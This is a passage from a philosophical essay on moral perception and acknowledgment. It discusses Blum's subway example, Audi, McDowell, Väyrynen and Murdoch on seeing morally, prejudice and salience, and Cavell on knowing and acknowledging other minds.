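Murdoch's virtuous peasant seems to see her neighbours fairly without working anything out. Philosophers disagree about whether this is really seeing, and they often discuss it through an example from Lawrence Blum. John and Joan are sitting on a subway train. One of the standing passengers is a woman in her thirties with two fairly full shopping bags. John is aware of her but pays her no particular attention, while Joan is distinctly aware that the woman is uncomfortable.

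In *Moral Perception and Particularity* (1994), Blum calls the difference between people who miss such things and people who see them "one of the most important moral differences between people", which is close to the middle claim. But he doesn't say what kind of seeing he means, as Jennifer Wright notes in her essay for Wisnewski's *Review Journal of Political Philosophy* (2007). Joan might be perceiving a moral property, attending to the right feature of the scene, or using her imagination.

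### What does Joan see?

Robert Audi thinks people can literally see wrongdoing. His example in *Moral Perception Defended* (2015) is a man slashing the tires of someone else's car. A dog could see the slashing, but a person who understands what it means to destroy someone's property can also see that the man is wronging the owner.

Audi argues that we perceive some things by perceiving others. We see a tree by seeing its shape and colours, and we see that a man is furious by seeing his red face and hearing him shout. Similarly, we see a wrong by seeing the features that make it wrong. A felt sense of wrongness combines with the ordinary perception to form one experience, and the person doesn't infer the wrongness from any premise. Critics object that we can perceive only what affects our senses, and that wrongness can't cause anything. Audi replies that when he sees a friend at an airport,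 her colours and shape affect his senses, but he still recognises the friend herself.

Preston Werner defends a bolder view, that badness can be part of how a scene looks to someone, much as shape is. In Blum's example, Audi would presumably say that Joan sees the bags dragging on the woman's arms and, in the same experience, senses that somebody ought to help. John sees the bags but doesn't sense this.

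But Blum says only that Joan is aware of the woman's discomfort. Although discomfort matters morally, it isn't a moral property like wrongness or injustice. A doctor or a furniture designer could notice it without any moral thought. So the example works even if nobody ever sees a moral property.

John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) makes a weaker claim, that a person knows what to do by being "one who sees situations in a certain distinctive way". John and Joan could agree on every fact about the carriage, but for Joan the woman's discomfort stands out as the reason to act. According to Wright, McDowell regarded the comparison with perception as "no more than a model".

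Vance and Werner (2022) make this a psychological claim in *Attentional Moral Perception*. They propose that perceptual attention tends to go to the morally relevant features of a situation, and that redirecting it can change what people judge and decide. These features are mostly ordinary, such as a wince, if somebody's cruelty caused it, or the colour of a traffic light, if a driver has just hit a pedestrian. Werner now recommends this view, which is more modest than his earlier one, at least to philosophers in McDowell's tradition. He and Vance think it explains everything those philosophers wanted to explain, including how a good person recognises that a situation calls for moral thought before applying any theory to it. They also cite experiments on gaze and attention.

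But attention to the right feature isn't enough. A pickpocket in the same carriage might notice the woman's discomfort before Joan does, because someone struggling with two bags has no hand free to guard her purse. Vance and Werner accept that a virtuous person needs more than well-tuned attention, such as the right beliefs. For McDowell, the extra requirement is part of the seeing itself, because the discomfort has to strike Joan as a reason to help. The pickpocket may also lack feeling. In *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, Hutton (2023) argues that emotions have a role that attention can't fill.

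Ratajczyk (2023), in *Moral Perception as Imaginative Apprehension*, thinks that philosophers have focused too much on how we register properties. Drawing on Murdoch, he describes moral perception as exploring a particular person or situation with the help of images. He notes that some philosophers already think imagery plays a role in ordinary vision, helping us see a suitcase as a solid object although its back is hidden. One of his examples is an Indian farmer who lost mangoes to the 2022 heatwave. The farmer said that when he looked at his trees, he saw the trees his grandfather had planted and his family's legacy. Ratajczyk doesn't think the farmer first saw a failed crop and then interpreted it.

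On this account, Joan might see somebody at the end of a long day who will have nothing to hold on to if the train brakes, while John, if he looked up, would see a passenger with shopping. This avoids a problem for the literal view. Burning a cat, cheating on a spouse and corporate fraud have nothing visible in common, so it is hard to explain how anyone could recognise wrongness by its look. Ratajczyk's perceiver doesn't need to, because she explores a particular case, such as this woman or that fraud.

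But imagination can also supply things that aren't there. Joan, for example, is guessing about the long day. Ratajczyk discusses a newspaper columnist who wrote, after hundreds of refugees had drowned, that migrants were "like cockroaches". He regards this as a pernicious kind of imaginative perception. But he also describes the war diary of an SS soldier who recorded deaths and troop movements drily, without hatred or sympathy, and whose younger brother found this blankness terrifying. Murdoch calls the use of the mind "imagination" when it seeks the truth and "fantasy" when it serves the ego, but people can't tell from these terms which of the two they are engaged in.

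### Is it only fast inference?

The best-known doubt begins with an example from Gilbert Harman's *The Nature of Morality* (1977). You come round a corner and see young hoodlums pour gasoline on a cat and set it alight. You don't have to work out that this is wrong. Harman compares you with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." We have to mention a proton to explain her thought, because a proton made the trail. But your upbringing and moral sensibility are apparently enough to explain why you think the hoodlums are doing wrong. You would have thought so whether or not wrongness existed for you to detect.

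In *Doubts about Moral Perception*, Väyrynen (2017) raises a different doubt, which doesn't depend on whether there are moral facts. He grants that people may be able to see fairly complex properties, such as being a pine tree, and that their beliefs may influence what they see. He then imagines two witnesses to the burning of the cat. Norma is revolted, and the act immediately strikes her as bad. Alex shares her moral views but lacks her emotional responses, so he has to figure out that it is bad. A defender of literal moral perception can say that Norma perceives the badness and Alex doesn't.

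Väyrynen thinks there is a simpler explanation. A trained physicist watching a cloud chamber may say that she "just sees" a proton going by because she has made the same inference so many times that she no longer notices making it. Protons needn't be part of how the chamber looks to her. Norma could also be making an inference without noticing, with trained emotions that make the step to a moral judgment feel immediate. Everybody already accepts that people have habits of inference and trained emotions, so this explanation doesn't require a special perceptual ability.

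His strongest argument seems to be that we also respond in much the same way to things we aren't perceiving. A photograph of a child living in the street can strike us as showing something bad, and so can a description of a hit-and-run. If Joan's brother told her on the phone about a woman struggling with her bags while everyone else sat and read, Joan would probably react to that too, without having seen anything. A single ability to pick up on what matters, whatever the source, would explain all these cases.

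Wright argues that people can literally see cruelty, and that "seeing" it is not just having an emotion. If Joan watches some boys kick an old dog, she disapproves *because* she sees that they are being cruel, so her seeing it can't be her disapproval. That sounds right, but Väyrynen could accept it too, because a quick, unnoticed inference that the boys are being cruel could also come before her disapproval and explain it.

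Audi answers that even if someone needs background beliefs to acquire moral concepts, it doesn't follow that she infers each moral perception from those beliefs. Similarly, children need lessons to learn to read, but an adult who glances at a stop sign doesn't seem to infer the word from the letters. Väyrynen, however, counts a transition in thought as an inference even when the person can't state the premises, and he allows that the process may be more like recognising a pattern. This brings the two sides quite close, and part of their remaining disagreement is over where perception ends and thought begins.

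Neither the weak nor the strong claim about noticing depends on who is right. The weak claim doesn't because both sides agree that Joan has to register the woman's discomfort before she can respond to it. The strong claim doesn't require literal sight, since M improves her view of D when D may be dead.

The middle claim is more open to objection. If Väyrynen is right, two people can perceive exactly the same things and differ only in their habits of thinking and feeling about what they perceive. Beatrice and Clarice may differ in this way over the racist joke. John and Joan support the middle claim better, because John hasn't noticed the discomfort at all.

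Literal perception would matter more for moral knowledge. If we could see that an act is wrong as we see that a bus is passing, we could answer the sceptic who asks how anyone knows such things. But *A Hard Look at Moral Perception* (2014), by David Faraci, argues that showing that moral perception exists would not be enough to answer the sceptic, and that the rest of what is needed probably can't be shown. One difficulty is that to see a wrong by seeing what makes it wrong, we seem to need some prior grasp of how the two are connected. Audi thinks that a sensitivity to the right features is enough, and that even a child can have it before forming any general belief about, say, stabbings. That leaves the question of how anyone could tell whether the sensitivity is a good one.

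### Rules and silenced reasons

McDowell thinks that nobody could write a set of rules against which to check Joan's sensitivity. If Joan followed the rule "Offer your seat to anyone struggling with bags," she would offer it to a woman who is about to get off, or give it up when she herself has a broken ankle. She can add exceptions for these cases, but McDowell believes that however carefully someone drafts the code, applying it mechanically will sometimes strike them as wrong.

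McDowell draws on Wittgenstein to argue that Joan can respond consistently without a rule, rather than just reacting to each case as it comes. Suppose a pupil who has learned to "add 2" reaches 1000, writes 1004, and thinks he is going on in the same way as before. We could give him a further rule for interpreting the first, but he could misapply that as well. Even in arithmetic, then, people go on in the same way partly because they share a training and a sense of what counts as doing the same thing. McDowell concludes that ethics is no less rational for depending on these. The comparison shows that Joan can be consistent without a formula, but it doesn't show that her training was any good, because nearly everyone agrees about adding 2, while people with different moral training often disagree about what to do.

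McDowell's other well-known claim is that a moral requirement can *silence* competing reasons. Joan is tired and would like to go on sitting. McDowell thinks that if she is fully virtuous and sees what the situation requires, her wish to sit doesn't count against getting up at all. On the usual view, it does count, but the woman's need outweighs it. For McDowell, someone who still wants to sit but stands up anyway has self-control, which is admirable but falls short of virtue. Bakhurst (2022), in *Categorical Moral Requirements*, explains that this claim is part of McDowell's argument against Philippa Foot that moral reasons don't depend on what a person happens to want.

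Silencing would give attention a very large role in ethics. If Joan sees the situation properly, she has nothing left to weigh. This is how Murdoch could say of herself that if she attended properly, she would have no choices.

But some sacrifices are large. Suppose Joan misses her father's last birthday to take an injured stranger to hospital. It would be strange, and not obviously virtuous, if the birthday had ceased to matter to her. *Virtuous Construal in Defense of Silencing* answers this sort of worry by arguing that silencing is rarer than people usually suppose, so virtuous people needn't be detached or unfeeling.

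A further problem for the middle claim is the passenger who sees exactly how uncomfortable the woman is but stays in his seat because he is lazy. McDowell would say that he doesn't see her situation quite as Joan does, because his desire to sit clouds his view of it. That may sometimes be true. But if every failure to act counts as a failure to see, no example could be evidence against the claim, and we would learn nothing from it about how people differ.

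Many defenders of principles reply to McDowell that a principle doesn't have to work like a checklist. "Other people's discomfort is a reason to help them" still holds in the case of the broken ankle, because a reason can be outweighed and still be a reason. Joan needs judgment to apply the principle, but that doesn't make it useless. Jonathan Dancy, who goes further than McDowell in rejecting principles, thinks that even reasons like this one don't always count in the same direction. But Smith (2006) reports in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement* that Dancy still thinks a principle can serve as a "reminder" of the kind of importance a feature can have.

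Another reply comes from Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, who asked in 2000 how anybody learns moral words. A child hears adults call a few dozen acts kind and can soon pick out new ones. She couldn't do this unless kind acts had something in common, and it should be possible in principle to say what that is. A follower of McDowell can answer that only people who share the concern behind the word can see what kind acts have in common, and that they can state it only in words like "kind" and "considerate". That is plausible, but it leaves room for principles that use such words, including fairly useful ones like "Don't be cruel".

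Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, whom Ratajczyk quotes, argue that moral perception fails in hard cases. Someone may "just see" that it is wrong to kill a small child for fun, but not whether it would be wrong to have an abortion late in the second trimester after a rape, when the child would have a serious disability and the father objects. Ratajczyk agrees, but replies that perception isn't always instantaneous and that complex situations take more imaginative effort. More effort would surely help people understand the woman's position. But two people could both understand it well and still disagree about the moral status of the fetus, and it is unclear what either could perceive that would settle the disagreement.

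### Seeing only true things, and still seeing badly

Some mistakes in moral perception come from false beliefs. Audi mentions an onlooker who takes a vigorous exchange between two friends for intimidation, when the friends had planned it in advance. Learning about the plan would correct the onlooker's mistake. But a person can also have every fact right and go wrong in what stands out to them.

In *Harmful Salience Perspectives* (2022), Ella Whiteley suggests that one reason some women who have been raped don't go to court is that they don't want the rape to become the most salient thing about them. Suppose a woman does testify, and her colleagues hear about it. They believe her, they are sorry, and none of them thinks any less of her. But when she presents the quarterly budget, they think of the rape before they think of the budget. She has good reason to object to this, even though none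 of them believes anything false.

Jessie Munton argues in *Prejudice as the Misattribution of Salience* that prejudice can consist entirely in how someone's information is organised, even if all of it is true and well supported. Suppose a man knows many facts about an immigrant group in his town, including accurate crime figures. Whenever he meets a member of the group, he thinks of the crime figures but not of equally accurate facts about their jobs and families. Christopher Mole also argues that a person can fail morally in what is salient to them, even when their beliefs are not at fault.

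The colleagues may not hold any false belief about the woman. Some may secretly think that the rape is the most important fact about her, but others could sincerely deny it and be annoyed with themselves for thinking of it again, much as people can't get a tune they dislike out of their heads.

It is harder to rule out that the real wrong lies in how they will treat her. They may speak to her too gently or keep her off a stressful project. To test this, we can suppose that they treat her exactly as before, but she finds out what they were thinking during her presentation. Many people will say that she still has a complaint, which supports the strong claim in the same way as the version of the case in which Samir enjoys Ruth's silence. It may be unfair to blame the colleagues, since nobody chooses what comes to mind, but they can still try to change it, for instance by concentrating on the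 budget.

A general rule to think less about such facts can't be the remedy, because which facts should stand out depends on who is dealing with the woman and what they are doing together. Her doctor may need to have the rape in mind when examining her, and a friend who never seemed to remember it could hurt her too.

### Does trained vision repeat the prejudices of its society?

Joan learned whom to notice mostly from the people around her. Perhaps she is quick to see that a tired woman who reminds her of her mother needs a seat, but slow to see that a badly dressed man clinging to the pole needs one too. He is ill, but she takes him to be drunk, and if asked, she would say that she simply saw a drunk.

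Murdoch would blame Joan's ego, but Joan may not be selfish at all. Blum criticised Murdoch in a 2012 essay for neglecting social causes like these. Lincoln argues more specifically in *Reconsidering Moral Perception* (2020) that growing up under oppressive norms suppresses people's ability to see moral reasons.

This leads to the charge that ethical theories like Murdoch's and McDowell's are conservative, because they rely on the vision of a virtuous person and give that person no external standard for criticising their society's norms. McDowell seems especially open to this charge. If the right response is whatever a virtuous person would see as right, and it takes virtue to recognise a virtuous person, then a complacent community can certify its own members as virtuous. Vance and Werner compare the virtuous person's skill, as McDowell conceives it, to that of an expert birdwatcher. But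 a birdwatcher who is unsure of an identification can catch the bird or test its DNA, while someone unsure of a moral perception has no equivalent test.

Bridget Clarke concedes in *Iris Murdoch and the Prospects for Critical Moral Perception* (2012) that Murdoch offers no standpoint outside a society's norms, but argues that Murdoch still gives people considerable resources for criticising the status quo.

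One way people can correct what they see wrongly is probably by learning more about words like "cruel" and "brave", which describe and evaluate at the same time. Murdoch holds that people never finish learning such words. Van Domselaar (2020), in *All Judges on the Couch?*, cites Clarke's comparison with a jazz musician, who plays a well-known tune in a personal way and so brings out something that was already in it. A man whose parents beat him and called it "discipline" may come to see that the beatings were cruel, even if he learned the word "cruel" from his parents.

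So people can criticise their society in its own vocabulary, but this doesn't make them likely to improve it. The same parents may have taught him "indecent" and "disloyal", and he might look again at his neighbours and decide they are more indecent than he had realised.

### What can correct the way people see?

Murdoch's remedy is to look again. This suits someone like M, who suspects her own jealousy and can try to discount it. But it is slow, and van Domselaar stresses that a person may see better too late to prevent an injustice. The person also needs a reason to look again. Joan isn't jealous of the man at the pole and has nothing to gain from thinking him drunk, so she may never suspect she has misjudged him.

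Other people can tell Joan what she has missed. The man might say that he has just had chemotherapy, which she could not have learned from his posture however lovingly she looked. The woman with the bags might say that she has been sitting all day and would rather stand. Testimony is especially useful against social prejudice, because the people who face that prejudice often notice what others don't. But Joan's training also affects whom she believes, so if she thinks the man is drunk, she may not believe him about the chemotherapy.

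Argument can also help, as Väyrynen describes. If we suspect that two lines only look unequal, we measure them. If we suspect that an act only looks wrong, we usually imagine it from another point of view or look for a relevant feature we missed. He takes this as further evidence that moral "seeing" is a transition in thought. Whether or not he is right, this way of checking means that moral appearances are open to reasons. He mentions people who used to see nothing wrong with eating meat, but saw it differently once their beliefs had changed.

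Some appearances don't change. Väyrynen also considers a person who decided long ago that there is nothing wrong with affection between gay people but still feels disgusted by it. This person's considered belief is clearly a better guide than their reaction, and they should treat gay couples according to that belief whether or not the disgust ever fades. The case is an important exception to the view that ethics lies mainly in what people notice, since this person needs to disregard what they notice.

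Principles are most useful for comparing cases. Each of Joan's decisions to give up or keep her seat may look reasonable on its own. But if she wrote down her last fifty journeys, she might discover that she had stood up for eleven women and no men, although several of the men had been older and frailer. Applying the principle "treat similar needs alike", she could then see that something was probably wrong, which she could not have learned from looking at any one passenger. To judge whose needs were similar, she would still have to notice them.

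Principles can be as prejudiced as perceptions. People have defended slavery and the subjection of women on principle, and they got those principles from their societies too. Followers of Kant hope to avoid this problem by grounding morality in reason itself, which would provide the external standard that Murdoch lacks. Bakhurst argues that ordinary moral reasons don't need such a grounding. If no such grounding is available, Joan can't get outside her society's views by appealing to principles any more than she can by looking again, and she can only use each to check the other.

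## What does Stanley Cavell's idea of acknowledgment add to noticing?

Joan might see exactly how uncomfortable the woman with the bags is and still not move. McDowell would say that she doesn't see the situation quite as a virtuous person would. Cavell (1926–2018) thought that someone like Joan may see well enough, and that her failure lies in how she responds to what she knows. He reached this view through an old puzzle about how anyone can know what another person feels.

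### The problem of other minds

Philosophers call the puzzle the problem of other minds. Witherspoon, in *From Deflection to Acknowledgment* (2024), takes the British philosopher A. J. Ayer's version as typical. Ayer starts from the premises that I have direct knowledge of my own experiences and cannot have it of anyone else's. If Anna judges that she has a headache, the headache itself proves her right. To know Ben's headache in the same way, she would have to have it, and Ayer thinks she could do that only by being Ben. She would have to become another person while remaining herself, which is a contradiction.

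That leaves Anna with Ben's behaviour. Ayer doesn't think that pain simply is wincing and groaning, so she has to infer the pain from the behaviour, and he proposes that she does this by analogy. When she clutches her head, she is usually in pain. Ben seems to be made much as she is, so when he clutches his head, he is probably in pain too. A sceptic will object that Anna can never check this, because checking would require direct knowledge of Ben's pain, which she lacks. Ayer replies that it is unreasonable to demand something logically impossible.

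Witherspoon thinks the analogy fails for a different reason. Suppose Ben hits his thumb with a hammer. If Anna wanted the best possible grounds for thinking it hurt, she ought to hit her own thumb and compare the hopping and cursing. She would also have no grounds for a judgment about anyone who behaves as she never has, such as a man who tears his clothes and pours dust on his head beside his dead child. Yet few people would doubt that he is grieving. The analogy also makes Anna keep checking herself when she could be finding out about Ben. (Witherspoon grants that someone who has never lost a close relative may not fully understand grief. But this limits their grasp of what grief is, and doesn't stop them from telling that the man feels it.)

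Many philosophers now hold that we can simply see what people feel. Gomes (2017), in *Perception, Evidence, and Our Expressive Knowledge of Others' Minds*, sorts most accounts of how we know other minds into those that appeal to perception and those that appeal to inference. Audi and Väyrynen divide in much the same way over whether we can see wrongs. Cavell instead asked what the sceptic about other minds wanted in the first place.

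### Two brothers with one pain

Ayer and the sceptic agree that the ideal way for Anna to know about Ben's pain would be to have it herself. They disagree only about whether she can know about it without having it. In his 1969 essay *Knowing and Acknowledging*, Cavell asks what Anna would learn if she could have Ben's pain.

Cavell adapts a story by Alexandre Dumas about two Corsican brothers, whom he calls First and Second. Whatever hurts First also hurts Second, in the same place and just as badly, even if they are miles apart. Nothing else hurts Second, so he feels nothing when he cuts his own hand. If somebody whips First, both brothers writhe, and treating First's wounds relieves them both. Cavell says that this is literally one pain in two bodies. In *Seeing People and Knowing You*, Bäckström (2013) admits that it is unclear whether we can fully imagine this, but thinks that if we object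 too early, we will miss the lesson.

When First feels the whip, he knows from the feeling that *he* is in pain, but not that Second is. He may also know that Second is in pain, because Second has told him or he has watched Second writhe, but anyone else could have found out in the same way. Bäckström adds that First is badly placed to do anything about Second's pain, since he is in agony whenever Second is.

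Second seems to come closer to what the sceptic wanted, because he receives somebody else's pain, but he still doesn't know that *someone else* is in pain. He has no pain of his own to contrast with his brother's, so "He is in pain" and "I am in pain" amount to the same thing when he says them. If he cried "You're in pain!", it would be hard to tell whether he was comforting his brother or complaining. In Cavell's words, First is "not other in the relevant sense".

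Second does learn something from his pain. If his back stings and nobody has touched it, he can conclude that somebody is whipping First, which could be very useful. But then the pain is a sign from which he infers what is happening to First. He must already have found out by ordinary means what the sign stands for, and the sceptic doubts that anyone can do that.

So Anna could have Ben's pain and still not know him any better. She has to be separate from him to know that he is in pain, but the sceptic treats this separateness as the obstacle to knowing. Cavell doesn't claim to have refuted scepticism. Ben might still be pretending, and Anna might be wrong about him. But her ordinary knowledge of Ben isn't second-rate just because she can't have his pain, since having it wouldn't give her knowledge of him.

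Cavell also wanted to explain why the ideal is tempting. He thinks the sceptic begins with something true and frightening, that I may suffer without anyone knowing or caring and that others may suffer without my knowing, but is soon arguing about whether two people can have numerically the same pain. Cavell calls this *deflection*, and Witherspoon shows how it can spare people from admitting a failure, perhaps a careless one. Instead of saying "I did not realize that my colleague was upset", someone can say "I cannot really know whether my colleague was upset" and blame the human condition.

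### Failing to know and failing to acknowledge

One of Cavell's examples is a teacher who knows she is late for class. She can start as though nothing were wrong, or she can say, "I know I'm late. I'm sorry." The students can already see the clock, so by apologizing she is showing them that she knows and that she thinks their time matters. She has to know she is late to acknowledge it, but she can know it without acknowledging it. Cavell says that acknowledgment goes beyond knowledge "in its requirement that I do something or reveal something".

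Cavell thinks the sceptic confuses two uses of "I know". Cardoen illustrates them in *Cynical Self-Doubt and the Grounds of Sympathy*. If two museum visitors disagree about the date of a Picasso, and one has written a dissertation on him, she claims authority when she says "I know". If she says "I know you're in pain" to a friend, she is expressing sympathy, and it would be odd for him to ask about her qualifications. The sceptic treats the second remark as a claim to authority too, and finds the evidence for it inadequate.

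Cavell also distinguished between the two kinds of failure. Someone who fails to know may simply lack knowledge, while someone who fails to acknowledge has something present in them, such as indifference, coldness, confusion or exhaustion. Minar, in *The Problem of Other Minds Here and There*, points out that even people who treat someone like a stone are responding to a person, and haven't mistaken them for a stone. In the meeting, the five colleagues who missed Ruth's silence failed to know something. If Samir goes back to his laptop, he fails to acknowledge it. He may be afraid of the chair or tired of Ruth's projects, and telling him more about how she feels might not change anything.

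For Cavell, acknowledgment is "a category in terms of which a given response is evaluated", not another word for kindness. People may respond to suffering with sympathy, pleasure or nothing at all, and in each case we can ask whether they have acknowledged it. If one colleague offers to help Ruth with the plan, another smirks and a third looks at his phone, all three have responded to her, provided they know what happened. Once a person knows, doing nothing is no longer neutral. In a 1996 comment on an essay by Das, Cavell wrote that someone who hears "I am in pain" has "either to acknowledge it in return or to avoid it".

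Silence isn't always a failure, though. If a man at the next desk is fighting back tears, one colleague may look away to give him time to recover, and another because crying bores her. Only the second has ignored him, even though the two would look the same to an observer.

This is a problem for the middle claim, that moral differences between people lie mostly in what they notice. The helpful colleague and the one who smirks may have noticed exactly the same things. Julius King was a problem for the same reason, and a follower of Murdoch could explain him only by making good will part of "attention". Cavell's distinction lets us keep attention and good will separate and say that Julius knows his victims well but refuses to acknowledge them.

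### Avoidance

Forty years later, in "Notes Mostly about Empathy" (2009), Cavell said he had been dissatisfied with the essay because it had not gone far enough in saying that what philosophers regard as ignorance of another person is really "the refusal of knowledge", an avoidance or rejection of the person. As Minar notes, Cavell's book *The Claim of Reason* (1979) had already said that the alternative to acknowledging someone is "not my ignorance of him but my avoidance of him". The early essay allowed that we may simply fail to know another person, but on the later view much of what looks like that failure is a failure to acknowledge them.

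Cavell had found this pattern in Shakespeare's *King Lear*, the subject of "The Avoidance of Love", which follows "Knowing and Acknowledging" in his first book. Lear offers his daughters shares of the kingdom according to how much they say they love him. Two of them flatter him. Cordelia, who does love him, won't compete, and he banishes her. Cavell thinks Lear can tell which daughter loves him. On his reading, Lear wants a public show of false love because he can give land in return. Cordelia offers him real love, which would expose how much he needs it and how little he can give back, so he sends her away to avoid being seen.

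In the same play, the Earl of Gloucester jokes about how he fathered his illegitimate son Edmund, who is standing beside him, and says that he has had to acknowledge the boy. Cavell remarks that Gloucester has acknowledged only that he has an illegitimate son, and has not acknowledged Edmund as a person with feelings about being illegitimate.

*Othello* shows that people can also avoid someone by demanding knowledge. Saito, in *Acknowledgment Beyond Empathy*, mentions the "ocular proof" Othello wants of his wife Desdemona's infidelity. Othello could have talked to her and trusted her, but he asks for proof that would make trust unnecessary.

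These readings show what avoidance would look like, but not how common it is. An actor could play Lear as a vain old man who simply believes the flattery. Minar asks whether a person could understand pain and just be oblivious to other people's appeals, and he suspects that Cavell would call this avoidance. If Cavell always said this, no case could count against him, and he would share McDowell's difficulty that every failure to act threatened to become a failure to see.

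The five colleagues may well have been thinking about the deadline. Their response when Samir tells them about Ruth could be evidence, though far from conclusive, of whether they missed what was happening with her or avoided it. They would probably want to hear more if they had merely missed it, and would be more likely to say that Ruth is oversensitive, or that this isn't the time, if they had been avoiding it.

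In his later essay, Cavell is also wary of empathy, if empathy means feeling one's way into another person. That picture assumes a barrier between people, and someone who really got through it would end up like Second. "The fundamental problem", he wrote, is "to learn separateness." His example is a woman who spent seven years in prison for something she hadn't done and said afterwards that people had been quite empathetic towards her. He was dismayed to think that anyone might have said "I empathize with you." Minar explains that these words make her experience sound like the speaker's own and leave her little to add. It might be better to admit that one can't imagine what it was like, and let her decide whether to talk about it.

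### Cavell and Murdoch

In Murdoch's story of M and D, what matters is whether M comes to see D justly, so the example works even if D has emigrated or died. In Cavell's terms, however, the story lacks acknowledgment, because M reveals nothing to D, either while she despises her or after she has changed her mind. Even M's perfect manners begin to look suspicious, since they let her spend years in D's company without D ever finding out what M thought of her or having a chance to answer.

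Suppose M said, "I was unfair to you when you first came." D might be touched or furious, or reply that she had always known, and M couldn't control her response. Witherspoon calls this being *exposed*. When people say what they make of someone else, they also reveal something about themselves, and if they are wrong, they may show that they are naive or obtuse. They also give the other person a chance to hurt them. Murdoch's M takes a smaller risk, because if she discovers that she has been a snob, nobody else needs to know.

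It doesn't follow that M ought to confess. Confessing might make her feel much better, but D would learn that her mother-in-law had looked down on her for years. M could perhaps acknowledge D just by asking for her opinion and taking it seriously.

Cavell himself complained instead that M's sense of herself doesn't change. He thought she was only "overcoming snobbery in a particular case". Kuusela, in *The Notions of Self and Truth in Moral Perfectionism*, replies that nobody can overcome a prejudice in general. A person with one black friend may still be racist towards other black people, and has to learn to see and treat them differently too. Jamieson adds that M could not have looked again without some humility about her own way of seeing. These are good answers to what Cavell said about M, but they don't address the fact that D never hears about M's change of view.

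Cavell's acknowledgment also depends on the attention Murdoch describes, because people can acknowledge only what they know. Before M looked again, she might have taken D aside and told her, with real warmth, that it must be hard to marry into a family with better manners. M would have been open with D, but she would have been responding to a D she had mostly imagined.

D could then have corrected her. Cavell calls conversation "the golden path to — and from — the other", and one reason is that it lets people correct each other. If I take your embarrassment for anger, we can usually sort it out by talking. He also thinks people often find out what they feel by trying to say it, so a feeling isn't always fully formed and ready for a good observer to detect. If he is right, M can't learn some things about D by looking, however justly she looks, because D would work them out only in talking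 to her. Cavell admits that conversation can also mislead, since people use it to hide things.

### Does acknowledgment add anything to responding well?

Suppose Joan gets up and walks to the other end of the carriage, as if about to get off, and the woman with the bags takes the empty seat. Or suppose Joan asks her, "Would you like to sit down?" The woman gets the seat either way, so "acknowledging" her might seem to mean no more than helping her.

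Bäckström's account explains what is different about asking. She grants that we can see what people feel, as we can see a tree falling. When Peter smiles at his newborn baby, we can see that he is happy. But we can also say to him, "You're really enjoying this, aren't you?", which we can't say to a tree. If he answers, he and the speaker both know that he is happy, and each knows that the other knows. Bäckström calls this *shared knowledge*. Its mark is the word "you", though a look may be enough. In the first version, Joan knows something about the woman, while in the second they know it together, and the woman can also say that she would rather stand.

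Asking isn't always better, since some people would much rather find an empty seat than have a stranger notice how tired they look. Bäckström claims only that sharing knowledge makes two people vulnerable to each other's needs and requests, and so open to new kinds of criticism, not that we always owe others compassion.

Witherspoon says something similar about obligations. If Anna knows that Ben has a headache, she already ought to keep her voice down. If she then says "You've got a headache, haven't you?", she publicly commits herself to treating him as someone who has one. If she slams the door ten minutes later, he can call her inconsiderate or forgetful, whereas otherwise he might have thought she didn't know. The basic obligation comes from the headache and Anna's knowledge of it, and acknowledging the headache also makes her answerable to Ben for what she does next.

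In *Interpersonal Invisibility and the Recognition of Other Persons*, Tarasenko-Struc quotes John Rawls, who held that recognising someone as a person means responding to them and treating them in certain ways, and that these ways are bound up with our duties. On this view, people show that they recognise somebody as a person partly by accepting that they have duties to that person, so acknowledgment isn't an extra duty.

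Acknowledgment also takes more than behaving well. Witherspoon imagines telling a philosopher friend that your heart is broken. The friend replies that you give every appearance of heartbreak, that he can't strictly confirm it, and that he will treat you accordingly. Then he hugs you and hands you a tissue. This would be poor consolation. It might be worse if he kept his doubts to himself and you found out later, because you would have thought he believed you. In that case his behaviour would have been faultless, so your complaint must be about how he took what you told him. This gives some support to the strong claim that how a person attends can be good or bad even if it changes nothing they do.

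Cavell's idea is less helpful for deciding which response is right. A torturer knows that his victim is in pain and acts on that knowledge. Cavell would call this a terrible failure of acknowledgment, but the requirement to "do something or reveal something" doesn't explain why. It is a failure because suffering makes a claim on other people, and Cavell says little about what that claim is or when someone may refuse it. He even denies that we always ought to feel sympathy. Deciding how much to give a stranger whose story may be false requires other moral ideas, including principles.

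Avramides (2023), in *Knowing and Acknowledging Others*, sees a larger role for acknowledgment. She distinguishes knowing *what* others think and feel from knowing *that* they think and feel at all. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that perception gives us the first kind of knowledge but not the second. On Avramides's reading, Cavell thinks that asking how we know others have minds misunderstands our relations with them. We have to acknowledge the other person, which fundamentally means accepting that they are separate from us, rather than first establish that they have a mind and then decide how to treat them.

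This seems right about the train, where nobody seriously wonders whether the woman with the bags has feelings. But sometimes people need to know whether there is anyone to acknowledge, as with a crab, a machine, or a patient who hasn't responded since a brain injury. Doctors who suspect that such a patient is conscious have good reason to look for evidence, and it would be bad advice to tell them they were asking the wrong question.

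### When people know and can't help

Cardoen argues that we are usually well aware of other people's suffering but can do very little about it. He doubts that ignorance or refusal is the usual trouble, and he thinks that scepticism can grow out of our helplessness. For example, a man says "I feel your pain" to a dying friend, and it strikes him as a lie, because he can't take the pain away by feeling it himself. He begins to suspect that his sympathy is for his own benefit, since it relieves his distress and draws attention to how upset he is. Nothing short of taking over the pain now seems good enough to him, and because he can't do that, he does nothing. He ends up avoiding his friend only because he wanted to do too much for him.

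Cardoen models this man on Hamm, in Samuel Beckett's play *Endgame*, which Cavell had also written an essay about. Hamm has survived a catastrophe and can't forgive himself, or anyone else, for being alive. Cardoen's answer to such a person is that saying "I feel your pain" lets the sufferer know that somebody is affected by it, which is often a comfort, and can help the speaker recover enough to be useful. It was never a promise to remove the pain. He concedes that the suspicion is sometimes correct, since people do express sympathy to seem generous or to get the other person to stop crying.

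The idea of avoidance needs an important correction, because someone who stops visiting a dying friend isn't necessarily cold and may be thinking about him all day. Cavell can still say that this man has failed to acknowledge his friend, since Cavell's list of such failures includes exhaustion and confusion, and the friend is alone either way. But the man needs a different remedy from someone who is cold. Telling him to look again, as Murdoch might, could make things worse, because he already sees little except the suffering. It would probably help him more to hear that he can't do anything about the illness, and that his friend would like him to come for half an hour anyway.

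## What did Veena Das and other anthropologists find in everyday life?

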